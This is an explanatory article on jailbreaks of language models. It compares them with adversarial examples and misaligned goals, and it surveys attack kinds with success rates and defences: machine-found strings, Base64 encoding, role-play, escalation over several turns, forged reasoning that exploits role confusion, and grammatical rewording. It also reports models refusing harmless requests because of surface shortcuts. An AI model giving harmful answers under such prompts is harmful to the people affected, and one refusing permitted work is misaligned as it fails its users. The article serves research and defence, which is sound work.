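# Jailbreaks of language models: between adversarial examples and misaligned goals

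## What adversarial examples, jailbreaks and misaligned goals are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. People have shared jailbreaks on social media since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have been updating their models against them ever since. Researchers disagree about what kind of failure a jailbreak is. In some ways it resembles an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets wrong what it would otherwise get right. It also resembles behavior caused by a misaligned goal, an aim that a model pursues across situations and that its developers did not intend. The difference matters because a model with a misaligned goal may do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

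### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, they take an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, cut each passage off at some point and adjust a neural network until it predicts well what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It follows instructions poorly, probably because internet text contains few instructions paired with answers (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). It also reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its training text, from which it has learned a good deal of chemistry and computer security.

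Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Paid workers write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people compare several of the model's own answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. They look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes refusing instructions that could hurt someone. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse. Many products also add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones without changing the chat model itself.

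The grading instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count any answer that declines or avoids the harmful content as a refusal, even if it offers safer help instead. An answer that voices concern and then supplies the content counts as compliance. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes unwillingness from inability. For example, a chatbot without access to email might answer a request to send a threatening message by saying only that it has no way to send one. The study scores such replies as non-refusals because they report a limit without objecting to the harm.

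### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial examples fool image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. Take a picture $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$, and a classifier $f_\theta$ that gives each label $j$ a score. In the standard definition, which *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out, an altered picture $x$ is an adversarial example if

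$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_j\,[f_\theta(x)]_j \ne y_0 .$$

The left-hand condition means that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, and the right-hand one means that the highest-scoring label is now wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes explicit that the formula assumes the classifier labelled the original correctly and the altered picture still shows the same thing.

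The classic example is a photograph of a panda, which a classifier labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the photograph with ε set at 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The classifier labelled the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, the human eye cannot tell the two pictures apart.

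Finding such a picture takes no guesswork. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error $J$ with respect to the picture, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the error grow. Then the attacker moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

To see why such a small nudge is enough, suppose the classifier adds up its $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. The nudges then shift the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the total moves by around a thousand times the size of an average weight. Real classifiers are more complicated than a sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same thing to happen. They compared a classifier with excellent test scores to a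 "Potemkin village", because it works on naturally occurring pictures but fails on pictures that would not occur naturally. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same kind of change as in the panda picture.

Some researchers use the term more broadly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, with no requirement that the change be small. By that definition, a jailbreak is an adversarial example if answering a harmful request counts as a mistake, and Carlini and colleagues use the term that way. The narrower sense is more useful here because it doesn't settle in advance how similar jailbreaks and adversarial examples are.

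### Jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack using two prompts. A safety-trained model refuses a prompt P, and the attacker submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P. In one of their milder cases, Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused to advise on cutting down a stop sign but answered when the same request was written in a text encoding meant for computers. Other jailbreaks rely on role-play or persuasion.

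This test checks whether an answer is on topic, not how good it is. A bath bomb recipe given in reply to a question about a real bomb counts as unclear. Wei and colleagues did not grade accuracy, though they report that jailbroken answers often looked informative. This matters when reading success rates, because an attack can count as successful even if the answer is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize many automated graders for counting every non-refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

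Rando and colleagues explain that an attack on an image classifier needs a limit, ε, on how much it changes the image, because the right label depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" doesn't reveal a flaw in the classifier, so researchers limit the change, often to 8/255 per pixel value. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a language model is never supposed to give harmful answers, whatever the attacker writes.

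"Harmful" has no formal definition either, and researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no definition of harm is universally valid and that it makes sense to judge answers by what the developer intended. So the same answer could be a jailbreak on one company's model and acceptable on another's.

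Some jailbreaks nevertheless work the same way as the panda image. Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models that accept pictures along with text. They computed small changes to a picture's pixels that made the models write toxic text, which the unaltered picture did not. Attacks through text alone were much less successful at the time. With the attack text placed after the question, the stronger of two existing methods succeeded in 84% of cases against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but in only 8% against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output. The team then showed that brute-force search could find working inputs where the standard methods failed, so Vicuna's apparent robustness was at least partly due to weak search methods rather than safety training.

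### Misaligned goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. In a harmless example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

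The agent could still avoid pits, but it had the wrong aim. The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, which means learning something that matches the intended rule in training but departs from it elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that such failures can arise even when the training feedback is correct, as it was here, since the designers did want the agent to collect the coin. Misaligned goals can also come from feedback that rewards the wrong thing.

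"Goal" here describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal from what it did, and they admit that more than one goal can fit. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, for example, but their further tests favoured "move right".

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better understanding of the environment tends to fix a system's lack of skill, but can make the effects of a wrong aim worse, because the system then pursues that aim more competently.

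### Knowledge, tendency and refusal

A model may have the knowledge to do harm, a tendency to do it, or a habit of refusing to help with it, and none of these implies the others. A locksmith, for example, knows how to open other people's doors but does not burgle houses, and may refuse to teach a stranger. If a con artist talks the locksmith into giving a lesson, the refusal has failed and the locksmith has revealed the knowledge. The lesson doesn't show that the locksmith wanted to burgle houses, though it may raise doubts about how committed the locksmith ever was to the rule against teaching strangers.

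Experiments on the internals of language models give some support for distinguishing these. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and scored each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) by how much it contributed to them. They then set to zero the parameters that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, about 0.0005–0.001% of the total. Harmful answers under jailbreaks fell sharply, while the models largely kept their general abilities.

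The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the models had kept the knowledge. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced incoherent text and could neither decline nor comply. The pruning damaged the models' ability to compose harmful answers, which is different from a tendency to give them. To find a tendency, a researcher has to look at what a model does when nobody is trying to elicit harmful behaviour.

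*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, accepts that capability alone creates a risk. But it argues that this risk is of a different order from the risk created by a propensity to misbehave, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Jailbreaks complicate this reassurance because the person giving the instructions may be the attacker.

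### How the three compare

| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak | Misaligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person see the change? | Usually not | Usually; most are readable text | Often; the situation has changed, as when the coin moves |
| Does its meaning matter? | No; it looks like noise | Usually, though some are gibberish | Yes; the model acts on features of the situation |
| Who finds it? | Mostly an algorithm | Ordinary users and experts, sometimes an algorithm | Testers, or anyone who uses the model in new conditions |
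| Error or competent act? | Error | Often a competent act | Competent act towards the wrong aim |
| Is an attacker needed? | Yes | Yes, in the usual case | No |
| Does the behaviour hold across contexts? | The error depends on the altered input, though other models often share it | One method can work on many requests; what lasts without it is disputed | Yes, by definition |

Several cells have exceptions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that some altered pictures also mislead people who have only a moment to look, so the changes in adversarial examples are often invisible to people but don't have to be. Rando and colleagues note that automated searches for jailbreaks typically produce gibberish, and that the best attacks often come from human experts.

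The competence row of the table separates jailbreaks from the panda image. Wei and colleagues see a jailbreak as drawing out an unsafe capability, whereas the classic adversarial example causes an error. But a clear and accurate answer to a jailbreak is also a mistake by the developer's standard, even though it is a success by the user's. The distinction is less firm than the table suggests even for image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues observe that failures of skill and failures of aim are hard to separate in models that learn from labelled examples, and they cite adversarial examples as an instance.

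So a jailbreak involves an attacker, like an adversarial example, and produces coherent behavior, like a misaligned goal. This raises the question of whether jailbreaks expose dispositions or only override refusals. A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass is fragile even before anyone drops it. A jailbreak might likewise reveal a tendency the model already had, or the attacker might supply the harmful aim and the model only the skill to carry it out.

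Researchers have a long history of proposing defences that attackers then broke. How informative this robustness record is about misalignment depends on what jailbreaks do. If they expose dispositions, each broken defence is some evidence about what training left in the model. If they only override refusals, the record is mainly evidence about how well refusals withstand attacks, and a model could do badly on it while behaving well for everyone who is not attacking it.

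*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) scored models separately on jailbreak resistance and on misalignment. Jailbreak safety ranged from 0.09 to 0.99 across 41 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to resist jailbreaks somewhat better (an average rank correlation of +0.26) and to do very slightly worse on misalignment (−0.14). For the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the two correlations were +0.80 and −0.90, while for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models all the correlations were positive. These results are a reason not to use one score as a stand-in for the other, but five to eight models from each of these developers are too few to show how the two are related.

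## The kinds of jailbreak and what each exploits

Jailbreaks range from nonsense strings found by a computer to conversations that could take place between two people. The table orders them from those most like an altered image to those most like persuading a person.

| Kind | What changes in the input | Who usually finds it | Does its meaning do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-found strings | Apparent nonsense follows the request | A search algorithm | Mostly not, as far as a reader can tell |
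| Re-encoding or translation | The request appears in a cipher, a text encoding or a rarer language | Users and researchers, sometimes with a model's help | The meaning stays the same; the unfamiliar form does the work |
| Long runs of sample answers | Many examples of an assistant complying come first | Researchers | Partly; the examples set a pattern |
| Gradual escalation | The harmful aim emerges over several messages | Users and professional testers | Yes; each message builds on the last |
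| Role-play | A story or character surrounds the request | Ordinary users | Largely |
| False justifications | The user gives a reason or claims authority | Ordinary users and researchers | Yes, when the reason changes the answer |

### From nonsense strings to persuasion

The best-known method for finding nonsense strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Like the attack on the panda picture, it uses the model's gradients, here to find a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. These strings rarely look like language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, which means that a language model gives their tokens (words or pieces of words) an average probability of less than one in a thousand.

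The strings are also fragile. The defence in *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority of the answers. It reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta.

Even so, the strings may not be meaningless to the model. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts into ordinary English. In 83 cases the paraphrase replaced the nonsense with a recognisable instruction, most often to answer in a certain format, in programming code or in a certain tone. To check whether the paraphrases had added meaning that the strings lacked, the team showed people one of Vicuna's answers with two paraphrases and asked which prompt had produced it. The participants chose correctly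 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of these strings seem to work as garbled versions of the tricks people write by hand.

Random changes to a request can also jailbreak a model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tried altered versions of a request until the model complied with one, and found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the topic of the request.

Attacks that translate a request can look far more successful than they are. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training text had a measured success rate of 96.0% when a program checked only for stock refusal phrases, a method that can count garbled answers as successes. The rate was 2.7% when a language model graded the answers by stricter instructions.

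Long runs of sample answers in a prompt make compliance look like the natural continuation of the text. In its review of earlier work, *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success grows with the number of examples along a power law, with no sharp threshold. According to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), attacks that rewrite the request need no examples, so they are generally more flexible and easier to reuse on other models.

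In gradual escalation, no single message has to look alarming. Pratap and colleagues tested a similar attack, which splits a request across four messages. It succeeded in 42.1% of conversations with six open-weight models, ranging from 5% for OLMo to 76% for DeepSeek-R1. Four of the six had refused all 100 of the study's single-message jailbreaks, yet all four complied in some of the split conversations. A monitor that checked each conversation as it grew flagged only 12% of the successful attacks.

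In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks for the answer as part of a story, often from a character who has no rules. Wei and colleagues tried one popular example on their 32 main test requests, and it worked on 75% of them with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3.

False justifications state the request openly and give a reason to grant it, such as research or a professional duty. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) applied techniques of human persuasion in this way, and *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that different techniques work on different models. But in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more often when the request came with a claim to legal authority, however the researchers worded the claim. Rewording it barely changed the number of refusals from a Llama model, but for Apertus,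 a Swiss open model, rewording the claim to be a lawyer raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200.

Persuasion can sometimes change only a few of a model's refusals. Salespeople use the "door in the face" technique, opening with a very large request so that the next one seems small. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that only 1.9–15.0% of the benchmark requests each model refused were open to persuasion at all. Changing what the user asked for had a much larger effect, which suggests that these refusals depended heavily on what the answer would provide. Models always complied with 263 of 265 rewritten requests, whereas their earlier refusal rates implied about 29 if rewriting made no difference.

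A rewritten request may no longer be a jailbreak if it changes what the user is asking for. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. According to accounts collected by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the model had refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and researchers then turned its output into tests by hand. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw the government's report, said the model was working as intended. By Wei and colleagues' definition, whether this was a jailbreak depends on whether the fixes count as a response to the request that Fable had refused.

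### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes. They call the first "competing objectives". A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with a specific cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text a refusal seldom comes after an enthusiastic yes, so pretraining then makes it more likely that the model will continue with the answer.

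To test this explanation, the researchers changed the part of each prompt that was supposed to make the jailbreak work. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the test requests when the prompt dictated an enthusiastic opening for the reply, and to 6% when it dictated a bare greeting. Rules that forbade the usual phrases of a refusal succeeded on 25% of the requests, and the same rules reversed succeeded on none. There were only 32 requests, so these differences amount to five and eight answers, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

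The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's capabilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers a vast range of text, including codes and rare formats, while safety training covers much less. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, the computer text encoding from the stop-sign case, which worked better as an attack on more capable models. With both request and answer in Base64, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3, but only 3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't read the encoding.

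Role-play and false justifications fit best under competing objectives, because they give the model a reason or an instruction to be helpful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives. Long runs of sample answers belong in the same category, because the model's tendency to continue a pattern competes with its training to refuse. Re-encoding and translation are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. Gradual escalation exploits both weaknesses, because each message asks for ordinary help and safety training may have included few requests whose harm appears only over a whole conversation.

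Machine-found strings are harder to classify, and Wei and colleagues did not test them. GCG searches for strings that make the model begin its reply agreeably, which suggests competing objectives, but the strings are unlike anything in safety training, which suggests mismatched generalisation. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause for such attacks, a lack of robustness, which they attribute to too few training examples in some regions of harmful text. This is close to mismatched generalisation, but machine-found strings exploit the gap in training more precisely than other jailbreaks do.

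The two original causes also overlap. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. It also refused a harmless request framed the same way. This suggests that role-play attacks, which exploit competing objectives, work partly because safety training includes too few examples of them. Attackers can also exploit both causes at once. The strongest combination of simple techniques succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude v1.3. On both models, at least one of the attacks tested worked for every request.

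Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't fix either cause. The training objective behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, rewards preferred answers but also penalises the model for drifting from the base model and for getting worse at predicting text, so the objective itself includes a trade-off between safety and pretraining. The researchers had no access to the models' training data or parameters, so their evidence for both causes is indirect.

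### Mistaking who is speaking

A more recent account, role confusion, concerns how a model identifies the source of text. A chat model receives all its text as one stream, with hidden tags marking which parts come from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. These sources should carry different authority. For instance, the model should use a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source largely from how the text sounds, whatever its tag.

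Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put passages that sounded like a user inside the tags for tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user.

One jailbreak adds text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the harmful request is allowed. It succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that had resisted standard attacks almost completely. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rewrote the reasoning in a different style and kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. A probe that estimated how likely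 the text was to be the model's own reasoning gave the original forgery 79% and the restyled version 29%.

This jailbreak is readable, but its argument contributes little to its success. It exploits a usually informative cue, a style that marks text as coming from a trusted source. Role confusion may also help explain why long runs of sample answers work, since these imitate the assistant's earlier turns, but Ye and colleagues did not test that. Their account covers only jailbreaks that impersonate a more trusted source, so it does not apply when a user invents a research project but is still plainly a user.

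### Transfer between models

An adversarial image made for one classifier often fools another. If jailbreaks also transfer between language models, they probably exploit something the models have in common. An attack that works on only one model may depend on something specific to that model.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that GCG strings transferred well, even to commercial models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, largely reproduced those results on the open models from the earlier study but found poor and inconsistent transfer across a wider set of 13. They measured how much adding a string to a request raised the rate of harmful answers. For the six models whose safety training had used human or machine preferences between answers, the average rise was close to zero. Strings made for the smaller Llama 2 chat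 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. Fluent machine-made prompts also transferred poorly, so the poor transfer was not just due to the strings being nonsense.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found a clearer pattern in how jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from each of 20 models. They measured a prompt's strength on a model by the average score of the model's answers, with higher scores for harmful, useful answers. They then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another.

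To compare two models without involving refusals, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. They treated each such pairing as a link and compared the two models' sets of links, $G_A$ and $G_B$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the models share every link, and 0 means that they share none. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. This made the two models more similar and improved jailbreak transfer, even though the training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. That experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, because models from one family may share safety training as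 well as representations.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Meade and colleagues measured how often an attack works on a new model. Angell and colleagues measured whether the prompts that work on a new model tend to be the ones that were strongest on the first, which can be true even if few prompts work. Angell and colleagues also used a fixed collection of many strategies, while Meade and colleagues used attacks tuned to particular models, which are more likely to exploit a quirk of those models.

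Image classifiers offer a well-known parallel. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these classifiers rely on faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. They altered each picture so that a classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It must have learned useful patterns from the alterations, since the visible contents did not match the labels. On this account, adversarial pictures transfer because different classifiers learn many of the same patterns.

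Angell and colleagues' result is similar in that models with similar representations share weaknesses. But it doesn't show that jailbreaks exploit useful features, and the usefulness of the exploited features was the main point of the image experiment. Ye and colleagues come closer to showing this, because in ordinary use a text's style is a good guide to its source.

### Rewording a jailbreak

If a readable jailbreak works through its meaning, a faithful paraphrase should work about as well. Ji and colleagues tested this on three older models with one nonsense attack and two readable ones. The readable attacks were PAIR, in which a language model writes persuasive prompts and revises them based on the target's responses, and AutoDAN, which starts from human-written jailbreaks and improves them by evolutionary search. The table gives success rates on 50 requests before and after another model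 paraphrased the prompt once.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (nonsense) | 100% → 20% | 92% → 10% | not tested |
| PAIR (readable) | 100% → 36% | 86% → 30% | 92% → 56% |
| AutoDAN (readable) | 100% → 50% | 76% → 16% | 58% → 6% |

The readable attacks generally lost less of their success than GCG did, but most still lost more than half. On these numbers alone, they look much like adversarial images.

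But these searches keep whichever wording succeeds against the target, so part of a prompt's success may come from accidents of phrasing that any rewrite would lose. When the search ran against a Vicuna model that paraphrased its inputs, PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 76% without the defence. AutoDAN's success rate fell further, from 90% to 60%. A search can evidently find wordings that still work after being paraphrased.

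Jailbreaks that nobody has tuned to the target should therefore be weakened less by rewriting, and they were. Pratap and colleagues collected prompts mostly from public sources, made seven rewrites of each, and took a majority vote among the answers. Average success rose from 13.3% to 16.0%. Only two of the six models could have shown a drop, since the other four had refused every original prompt. Success rose from 24% to 32% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on IBM's Granite.

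Rewording can even help an attacker. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested the most effective prompts that users had shared online, which succeeded 47.7% of the time. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the rate to 60.0%, paraphrasing them with a language model raised it to around 70%, and adding typing errors to a tenth of the words raised it to 85.7%. One possible reason is that developers had already trained against the familiar wordings. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), by contrast, swapping in synonyms until prompts no longer resembled known jailbreaks cut their success rate against a defended system from 4.9% to 1.4%, perhaps because the swaps also damaged whatever had made the prompts work.

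Summarizing a prompt tests more directly than paraphrasing whether the story around a request matters, because a summary can remove the story. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, a model trained to reduce prompts to their core question counteracted all 77 jailbreak templates tested, so those templates depended on the added context. This makes the paraphrase results harder to interpret, since a paraphrasing model may also drop part of the story, which would change the prompt's meaning.

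Other readable attacks change the grammar of a request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) observed that refusals carry over well between languages but poorly to questions about the past. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that the weakness extends beyond tense. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and conditional sentences, without adding a story, a reason or a disguise, and gave 16 models ten tries at each. The most effective form raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

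They then searched a small Google model, Gemma 2, for a feature that responded to commands. Strengthening it turned every harmful answer to the rewritten requests into a refusal, while strengthening random features did so about 18% of the time. Weakening it on direct commands produced harmful answers in only 8% of cases, so the model was also using the content of the request. Klerings and colleagues found that commands dominated three public datasets used to train chat models. Training on more varied grammar cut the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%. Before this training, the model had apparently learned to refuse requests that were both harmful and phrased as commands.

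## The view that jailbreaks show the intended rule was not learned

In the grammar experiments, models had apparently learned to refuse requests that were both harmful and phrased as commands, which is not the rule their developers intended. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (Andréoletti, 2026) argues that jailbreaks in general reveal this kind of gap between the learned rule and the intended one. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members often debate the risks of AI. It disputes "alignment by default", the view that AI systems will pick up human values fairly easily because their training text is full of them.

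The argument concerns clear cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital. In outline:

1. The rule "don't help users do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm" is simple and common in the training text.
2. Developers train models heavily to follow it. Their feedback points the right way, since no grader would reward a nerve agent recipe, and companies have strong commercial reasons to succeed.
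3. Models know the rule. They can tell that a request breaks it, apparently even while jailbroken.
4. Models still break the rule when a request arrives in a rarer language, in the past tense or inside a data file, none of which makes it less harmful.
5. So training taught them a narrow substitute, which matches the rule on the training examples and departs from it elsewhere.

If capable models converged on human values by themselves, this rule should have been among the easiest to teach. Yet users jailbreak new models within days of their release, often with what Andréoletti calls "cheap tricks". Stopping jailbreaks after years of trial and error would not show that alignment had been easy, so the inference is weaker in the other direction.

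Critics had already concluded in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, that the leading AI companies could not control their own systems. OpenAI had worked hard to keep the chatbot from writing offensive or dangerous things, but users got round its training almost at once. The chatbot could explain why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway. The critics thought this lack of control was embarrassing in a chatbot but would be disastrous in a system where even one failure was too many. Their broader conclusion about control depends only on steps 2 and 4. It holds even if the model failed to recognise the request as harmful, so it implies less about what the model learned.

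### Goal misgeneralisation applied to refusals

Andréoletti classes jailbreaks as goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In a footnote to the essay, Andréoletti rejects the label "failure of adversarial robustness", which means that a model breaks on inputs designed to break it, because it doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon, by contrast, was wrong about what the picture showed.

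The two labels are compatible, however. *Goal Misgeneralization* treats goal misgeneralization as a type of robustness failure in which the system still behaves competently. One of its examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary breakdown. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and repeatedly incurred penalties. It could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

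A jailbroken model resembles the agent with the bad partner more than the one with the inverted view, because it writes a fluent answer and often has the information that the answer is harmful. But the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* also requires that the behaviour fit some other goal, and that goal is less obvious. The paper suggests one for InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting when a user asked directly. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative, whether or not the information was harmful.

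The paper presents its own example as uncertain, for a reason that bears on step 2. During training, OpenAI told the people who graded InstructGPT's answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case, the model learned what they taught it. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the grades on such questions were inconsistent. Later models have had far more training in refusal, so the premise that the feedback was correct is more likely to hold for them, at least in the clear cases that Andréoletti has in mind.

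A model may also know a rule and break it because of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. On their account, the model may have learned the rule along with a strong tendency to follow instructions, and the prompt makes that tendency override the rule. Similarly, a person who breaks a diet can still understand it. To support step 5, there should therefore be signs that refusal depends on the wrong things, as well as evidence that models break a rule they can state.

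### Signs of a narrow substitute

Signs that a model has learned to react to surface features are easiest to find in its responses to harmless requests. Such a model would likely refuse harmless requests that have those features, as well as answer harmful ones that lack them.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed. They trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests, then had another model rewrite each request to take out the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before the training and all of them afterwards.

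Adding ordinary harmless instructions to the training, and giving them four-fifths of the weight, only lowered the figure to 71%. The model still refused looser paraphrases, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet, 45% of the time. It had learned to associate refusal with the whole scene, including the parts that had nothing to do with harm.

Xue and colleagues remedied this by training on better contrasts. They replaced about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. The model's refusal rate on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, while the success rate of harmful requests rose only slightly, to between 2% and 8% depending on the benchmark. The study counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which is a crude measure, but it probably doesn't explain differences this large.

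Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found two such shortcuts in models that reason in writing before they answer. One was a set of sensitive words, such as "exploit". Models often scored almost perfectly on safety tests, but these words could also make them refuse harmless requests. The other was the chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's message. When the researchers removed only the template, the models refused fewer harmful requests.

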